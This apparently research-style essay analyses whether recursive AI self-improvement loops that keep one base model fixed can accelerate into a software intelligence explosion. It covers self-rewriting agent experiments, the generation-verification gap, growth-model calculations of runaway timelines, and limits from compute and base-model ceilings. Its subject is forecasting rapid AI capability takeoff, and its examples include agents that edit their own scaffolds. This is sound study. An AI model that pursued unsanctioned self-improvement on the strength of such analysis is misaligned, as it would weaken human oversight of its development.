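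Two changes altered how the agent works. It now divides its effort among five strategies, whereas the original always refined its best solution so far. It also sends the model a short summary instead of the full history, which made prompts up to 50 times shorter and left money for more attempts. Other changes had less effect. A new rule for choosing the final solution never changed a choice in the outside tests. Another change repaired a faulty scoring script on one task, so some of the rise in the grade may reflect the repair rather than better research, but the repair can't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

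The eight-day run doesn't show compounding, because the improver never changed. Weco's production agent did all the rewriting, using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Weco tested for compounding separately, in what it calls the ignition test. It had the version from step 47 run the outer loop and compared it with the production agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps from the same starting research agent. The new version's final grade averaged 0.780, and the production agent's averaged 0.782. The new version seemed to reach that level sooner, in about 20 steps instead of 40, but Weco considers three runs too few to tell.

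Weco chose a demanding comparison. If the two agents really are equally good at this job, a few days of automated search produced as good an improver as two years of human work did. A comparison with the simple agent that the search started from would have shown whether the rewrites made the agent a better improver.

### Old and new improvers compared

| Experiment | Older improver | Result with older improver | Result with newer improver |
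|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | simple coding agent | 39% | 50% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | simple coding agent | 28% | 38% |
| Hyperagents, 50 attempts with a fixed meta agent | simple meta agent | 0% | 63% |
| Hyperagents, 200 iterations with an editable meta agent | simple meta agent | 61% | 64% |
| AIDE² ignition test | production agent built by people | 0.782 | 0.780 |

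All the clear advantages in the table are over very simple improvers, such as a coding agent with only two tools. The newer system had no measurable advantage over the one strong improver. This pattern would appear if self-improvement quickly supplied what a simple agent lacked and then slowed down. Five comparisons are too few to establish that this happened, and none of them compares several successive generations, which would show whether each generation's advantage over the last grows or shrinks.

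### Why the loops flatten

All these systems kept the model fixed, and a scaffold can't do much for tasks that the model already handles well alone. Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA on competition mathematics and PhD-level science, with OpenAI's o3-mini available for the reasoning. Alone, o3-mini scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science. The starting agent averaged 76%, and later versions hardly improved. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning aids SICA added interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

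The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists before-and-after scores for many systems, which allow a rough comparison. The table shows some of these scores, along with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's result on the full benchmark. The last column is the gain divided by the starting failure rate.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (subset) | 17.0% | 53.0% | 43% |
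| Darwin Gödel Machine (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| HarnessFix (subset) | 45.3% | 57.3% | 22% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 53.2% | 61.4% | 18% |
| MemCoder | 68.4% | 77.8% | 30% |
| Live-SWE-agent | 70.6% | 75.4% | 16% |

Systems that started with higher scores mostly gained less, even as a share of their remaining failures. The comparison mixes different models and methods, and MemCoder doesn't fit the pattern. The score at which a loop levels off probably also depends on the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that used the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and reached 78.3% on the 60 tasks where the Huxley-Gödel Machine had reached 56.7%.

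Small gains are also hard to detect. If two agents each attempt n separate tasks and succeed with probability p, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

If two agents each have a success rate of about 50% on 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 9 percentage points, so noise would hide a real gain of 2 points. Reducing the error to 1 point would take 5,000 tasks per agent. Testing both agents on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but detecting a gain half as large still takes roughly four times as many tasks. With too few tasks, a loop keeps changes that scored well by luck and builds on them. The problem gets worse as more of the benchmark's tasks are solved by every version, because those tasks no longer help to tell versions apart.

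Without an outside test, a model has to judge its own work. It can improve this way only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues formalised this condition in December 2024 as the generation-verification gap, which is roughly how much a model's answers improve when it filters them using its own judgement.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and its own check accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 0.32/(0.32 + 0.18), or 64%, are right, a gap of 24 points over the model's original accuracy. Training on the accepted answers might raise the model's accuracy to about 64%. But the mistakes left in the training set all got past the check. If the model repeats those mistakes and still accepts them, the next round's training set will be no better and progress will stop. The decline in the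 quality of R-Zero's labels is a related failure.

Song and colleagues found that one version of the gap grows with pretraining compute. If that holds generally, a loop that keeps the same base model can't widen the gap that way. Running code provides a check that isn't subject to the model's blind spots, but research often lacks such a check. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a researcher who warns that a loop may stop after one round if the AI can't tell whether what it has developed is any good.

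### Restarting a loop that has stalled

A model's progress can plateau before the model reaches its limit. A single overall score can show that progress has stopped, but not what to try next. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), from November, cites an analysis of 1,338 post-training runs in which agents rarely rethought their approach when progress stalled. The paper's own system changes the diagnostic tests when it reaches a plateau, but keeps the same target benchmark.

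In the main experiments, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 studies a model's failures, writes or finds new training examples, fine-tunes the model and tests it again. The model is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. The system declares a plateau when the smoothed gain stays below 0.1 points per 10,000 new examples for three rounds. It then tries these changes in order:

1. It breaks the overall score into more detailed measures, such as the share of answers that run too long.
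2. It adds a harder version of the task, choosing the hardest level that another model still solves 20% to 60% of the time.
3. It adds a related benchmark that uses a different kind of task.

The developers ran separate loops for eight benchmarks in long-document reading and instruction following. Before the loops began, the model averaged 52.1 after fine-tuning on a common starting set. Loops that used only the target benchmark raised the average to 66.4, and loops that also changed their diagnostic tests raised it to 73.7 with a similar amount of new data. Both results are probably somewhat too high, because the developers picked each loop's best model using the same benchmark they reported.

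In one example, more detailed measures helped the agent find out why progress on two reading benchmarks had stalled, which the overall scores didn't reveal. The new measures showed that 31% of answers were cut off because they were too long. The agent traced this to training examples that lacked written-out reasoning, which clashed with the rest of the data. After it rewrote those examples, the share of overlong answers fell to 8% and both scores rose by about 3 points.

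Training on harder tasks also improved scores on easier ones. In one reading benchmark, the model has to keep track of several similar items hidden in a long text. Training on the eight-item version had almost stopped improving the score on that version, but the same examples still raised the two-item score by 2.1 points per 10,000 examples. Training on the easier versions did little to improve scores on the harder ones.

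The method doesn't help when a task has no harder version, no related benchmark and no useful way to break down the score. The developers have also tested it on only two kinds of skill, with one base model in the main experiments.

The system also edits its own scaffold when it keeps making the same kind of mistake. The developers used the resulting scaffold unchanged on PostTrainBench. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, it raised the plain average over seven benchmarks from 35.7% to 42.3%, and with GLM-5.2 from 30.3% to 37.2%. This resembles the test for a better improver, because the agent and the small models it had to train stayed the same. But the developers compared the scaffold with PostTrainBench's default one, not with an earlier version of their own, so some of the advantage may come from features that people designed. When they did compare their own early and late versions, the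 late one less often misdiagnosed a model's weakness, contaminated its training data or repeated a failed experiment. They counted only mistakes, and didn't measure whether the late version produced larger gains.

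## Could these improvements sustain a feedback loop on their own?

The self-rewriting agents improved quickly and then levelled off, but most of them could change only their scaffolds. A company that kept the same base model could also use RL, better training tasks and more efficient inference, and its AI researchers could work on all of these at once. The resulting feedback loop might well speed up at first. How long that lasted would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find and how much improvement one base model allows.

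### A loop that starts with one AI researcher

Eth and Davidson explain the feedback loop with a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power a researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. If this pattern continues, the workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and the loop fizzles out.

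If the second doubling requires only three papers and the third four and a half, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the total time never exceeds 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, however many doublings there are.

No real system could double infinitely often in eight months. The example does so because it puts no limit on how efficient a researcher can become. The dividing line between the two outcomes is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has also doubled and so each doubling takes the same time.

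### The growth model

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a standard model from growth economics in place of papers. It has a single measure of software quality, S. S doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when a capability gain speeds up research as much as twice as many copies would. The model works like this:

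1. AI systems do all the research, so the research workforce L grows in proportion to S.
2. Research input combines the workforce with the compute for experiments, C, as R = L^α C^(1−α). Because α is less than 1, doubling the workforce without adding compute less than doubles the input.
3. Software improves at the rate dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β), where a is a constant. A λ below 1 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and a positive β makes ideas harder to find as S rises.
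4. With C fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λα − β).

Progress therefore accelerates only if λα is greater than β. Davidson and Houlden write this condition as r > 1, where r = λα/β. They call r the returns to software R&D, meaning the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy example, r is about 1.7 in the case that accelerates and 0.6 in the case that fizzles.

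An r above 1 doesn't show how quickly progress accelerates. For that, let N be the number of doublings of S before the pace doubles, and T the time one doubling would take at the initial pace. The pace then grows as S^(1/N), with N = 1/(λα − β). Starting from S = 1,

dS/dt = (ln 2/T) × S^(1 + 1/N)

which has the solution

S(t) = (1 − t ln 2/(N T))^(−N)

The bracket reaches zero, and S becomes infinite, at

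t = N × T / ln 2

Forethought published a simulation of this kind by Tom Davidson. In one case, where N is 3 and T is 1.2 months, S runs away after about 5 months in the simulation, and the formula gives 5.2. In the other cases, the simulation gives 8, 3 and 1.3 months, and the formula gives 8.7, 3.2 and 1.1. Small differences are expected because the simulation defines T with the AI workforce held fixed.

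Those times assume that a company can apply every improvement immediately, without retraining. In a second version, half the compute goes to continually retraining the AI, which initially took 100 days to train. With the same N and T, runaway growth then takes 16 months, or 10 months if the initial training run took 30 days.

N = 3 is also a fast case, since Davidson's central guess in the same note was about five. Davidson and Houlden's later values imply even slower acceleration. With α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and r = 1.2, N is 20, which means software would have to improve about a millionfold before the pace doubled. So a loop can meet the condition for acceleration but speed up too little for anyone to notice.

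### Is r above 1?

Davidson and Houlden start from a measurement in image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then adjust it:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains can also make models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves models further | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
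| Researchers no longer get larger computers on which to try new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are guesses, and the final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Post-training contributes only 1.2 of the 4 in the third row. If research on post-training grew as fast as other research, r for post-training alone would be about 1.2 before any deductions. Applying only the deduction for experiments would lower it to 0.9, so by this rough calculation post-training alone is very close to the dividing line. Davidson and Houlden think experiments limit post-training less than pretraining, so that deduction may be too large. But they also warn that returns may diminish strongly when the base model stays the same.

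Eth and Davidson estimate that r is about 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware. They expect r to be near the higher end if prompting and scaffolding can produce large gains, and near the lower end if progress requires large experiments.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that training efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so 1% more research input has brought roughly 1% more efficiency. They also estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 6.5 points when training efficiency grows by a factor of e. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore make research about 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

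Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude had made them four times as productive. The company's models had by then gained 16 points since early 2025, which implies a productivity gain of 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, although the gain per point seems to be rising.

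This conclusion depends on efficiency and research inputs both tripling each year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But research inputs have probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation also covers all AI software, including new base models, so a loop that kept the same base model would have to reach the same threshold with fewer kinds of improvement.

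### What happens when the base model has a ceiling

Forethought's five-month case depends most on the assumption that improvements to an existing model can continue without limit. The simulation allows S to grow a millionfold through better prompts and tools alone.

Suppose instead that one base model allows S to grow by a factor H and no further. The pace has then risen by a factor of H^(1/N) when the room runs out, which happens after

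t = (N × T / ln 2) × (1 − H^(−1/N))

With N = 3 and T = 1.2 months, this gives:

| Room for improvement (H) | Increase in pace before it runs out | Time until it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.8 months |
| 100-fold | 4.6-fold | 4.1 months |
| 1,000-fold | 10-fold | 4.7 months |

A tenfold improvement in under three months would still be a dramatic event. But the pace would little more than double before progress stopped.

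The table's figures are optimistic because they assume the loop runs at full strength until it hits the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden instead assume that r falls steadily with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.5, which gives N = 3 when λα = 1, it drops below 1 after a third of the doublings to the ceiling. In that case, the pace peaks at only about 1.2 times its initial level with room for a tenfold improvement, and 1.3 times with room for a hundredfold improvement.

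Cunningham and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose overall efficiency A depends on two components whose compute requirements add up, so that 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, and AI systems improve only the second. A can't exceed A₁, however large A₂ becomes. Progress accelerates for a while and then stalls, unless AI systems start to improve the first component too. A base model that nobody replaces could be that first component.

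A new base model restarts the loop only if it raises the ceiling. Suppose the old system has reached its ceiling of ten times its original level. A new base with a ceiling of 20 would allow one more doubling, which raises the pace by 26% when N is 3. To allow another tenfold gain, as the old base did, the new one would need a ceiling of 100. The company would also have to repeat post-training on the new base to recover the earlier gains.

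### Why one base model might be enough

Past gains suggest that a base model can have a lot of room for improvement after pretraining. OpenAI's models gained 22 points on the capabilities index between GPT-4o and o3, while the quality of their base models hardly changed. Increasing training compute by a factor of e adds about 6.5 points, so the gain is equivalent to about 30 times more training compute. Davidson and Houlden guess that doubling a model's effective training compute is worth about 1.5 doublings of research output. The 22 points would then multiply S by about 160, though the extra compute o3 uses for its longer reasoning would reduce that.

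But today's models have already had reasoning training, so a loop that began now would start after that jump. Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models improve by 6.9 points a year when their base models are equally good. Converted in the same way, that is roughly a fivefold gain in S each year, though part of it may come from distilling stronger models.

Short rounds also help, because the AI researchers benefit from each improvement while they look for the next one. In the growth model, this cuts the time from 16 months to 5.

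More efficient inference feeds the loop most directly, as in Eth and Davidson's example, but it also has the clearest ceiling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, points out that a company can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity or store a weight in less than one bit. Suppose a company stores its weights in 4 bits and uses 40% of its chips' capacity. If speed rises in proportion, reaching both limits would let it run at most ten times as many copies (4 × 2.5). With N = 3, that would raise the pace 2.2-fold. Shorter reasoning and distillation into a small model that the company has already pretrained could each add more.

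The strongest reason to expect more room for improvement is that nobody knows which methods are undiscovered. For example, an upper limit estimated from the methods in the 2023 survey of enhancements would not have accounted for reasoning models. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers might find ways to modify parts of a trained network directly, or move to methods that need little training. Companies would have a strong incentive to look for them if training time became the main obstacle. Anson Ho of Epoch AI suggests that better RL environments alone might be enough for a software intelligence explosion, though he doesn't know how far they could go.

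### Why it might not be enough

One argument against a self-sustaining loop is that the base model limits how far these improvements can go. RL seems mostly to make a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, and the gains from agents that edit their own scaffolds have leveled off when the underlying model is fixed. These results suggest that frontier models have a limit too, but they come from small models or narrow tasks, so they don't show where it is.

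Gains may also transfer poorly beyond tasks that a program can check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the wider economy needs. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research, so weak transfer wouldn't stop a loop if improving AI mainly meant optimising for a clear score. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in speeding up inference, and less with new network designs. If AI research also depends on choosing promising directions, a lack of training data for that kind of judgement could limit the loop.

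Compute for experiments is another limit, since more AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, progress becomes only about 15 times faster. Even this estimate assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for scarce compute. If each discovery requires a minimum number of experiments, adding researchers beyond some point achieves nothing. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive.

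Careful planning could make some experiments unnecessary and shorten others. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI systems doing research could catch bugs before a run starts, stop runs once the result is clear, and predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Gains in efficiency also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

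Eth and Davidson wrote in March 2025 that experiments with fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding generally don't take much compute. This is much less true of RL now that post-training uses more than half of the leading companies' compute. Experiments with prompts and simple tools still generally take little compute, but there may be less left to gain from them.

### Improvements that work only at larger scale

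Some improvements to training help more when a developer uses more compute. If these improvements account for much of past progress, the historical record makes research look more productive than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tries to account for an estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without various techniques. Most techniques saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

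The Transformer, by contrast, needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the network design it replaced, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data, added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct.

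Suppose a developer adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips each year. Its software would seem to improve every year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. If its stock of chips had stayed fixed, that apparent progress would have stopped in 2017. Developers with limited compute could also miss good ideas, since a method that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small test.

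Ho and colleagues point out that when progress depends on scale, a new method can add much more capability at a large fixed training budget than at a small one. A leading company can have many chips even if the number is fixed, so a feedback loop there could gain more than small experiments suggest.

The evidence for scale dependence is disputed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the Epoch AI paper that produced the 22,000-fold estimate, found that scale-dependent progress was negligible in its data. In his February 2026 reply for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds the newer experiments suggestive but notes that they extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude in compute. He also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data probably explains this improvement more easily than scale does.

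The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out RL. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen newer techniques that the study didn't test, including the RL algorithm GRPO, and one of the researchers replied that these were outside its scope. So the study provides little direct evidence about post-training. But post-training may depend on scale too. Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If other methods also need a better or larger base model than today's, a company that never replaced its base model couldn't use them.

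Davidson concedes that the need for larger training runs could well block a loop, because it would lower r. In Forethought's article on data, he wrote that r would halve if software progress were half as fast with training compute held constant. In the example with r = 1.5 and λα = 1, each doubling takes 21% less time than the one before. If r fell to 0.75, each doubling would take 26% longer than the one before.

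Davidson and Houlden, though, had already cut r from 3 to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger computers on which to try new algorithms. This is largely the same effect, so halving their final estimate of 1.2 to 0.6 would count much of it twice.

### Three ways to run the loop

A company could rely on post-training alone, replace its base model occasionally, or retrain from scratch in every round.

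With occasional pretraining, the time between base models can limit progress. Suppose each new base takes three months to train and raises the ceiling tenfold, while the loop continues on the old one. With N = 3 and T = 1.2 months, the AI researchers use up the first tenfold gain in 2.8 months, the second in 1.3 and the third in 0.6. After each gain, they have to wait for the next base. Progress settles at a factor of ten every three months, only a third faster than at the start, when a tenfold gain would have taken four months.

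To accelerate further, the company would need base models that add more each time or take less time to train. Faster research could make both possible, because AI researchers waiting for a new base model could work on better pretraining methods. Eth and Davidson note that any number of training runs can fit into a limited period if each is shorter than the last by a constant proportion. If the first took three months and each later run took 75% as long as the one before, they would all fit into a year.

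Full retraining is subject to the same limit in every round. Davidson argues in Forethought's note that retraining needn't stop the acceleration. If the pace of research doubles after five doublings of software, the company can use a sixth doubling to halve the length of its training runs. That argument assumes the company has been shortening its runs all along and can spread each run over enough chips. The 16-month simulation starts with a 100-day run, so retraining slows it much more. It also updates one system continually, so retraining from scratch each time could take longer still.

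| Approach | What limits it | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training alone | the room left in one base model | improvements to a frozen base keep coming sooner for many months, with the same chips |
| Post-training with occasional pretraining | how often a new base arrives, and how far it raises the ceiling | gains flatten on a frozen base, then resume when the company applies the same methods to a new one |
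| Full retraining each round | the length of a training run | post-training gains run out within weeks, and most of the increase in research productivity comes from the base |

OpenAI's return to larger investments in pretraining in 2026 fits the second row, but it doesn't show that post-training could no longer produce gains. A company with a growing supply of chips has reason to train a better base model even if the old one could still improve.

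A more informative test would give two teams of AI agents the same base model and the same number of chips. One team would keep the base model, and the other could replace it whenever it judged that worthwhile, using its own chips for the pretraining. The company would compare how quickly each team's latest system solved new research problems. If the team that kept its base model matched the other for a year and its progress was still accelerating, post-training alone would look much more capable of sustaining a loop.
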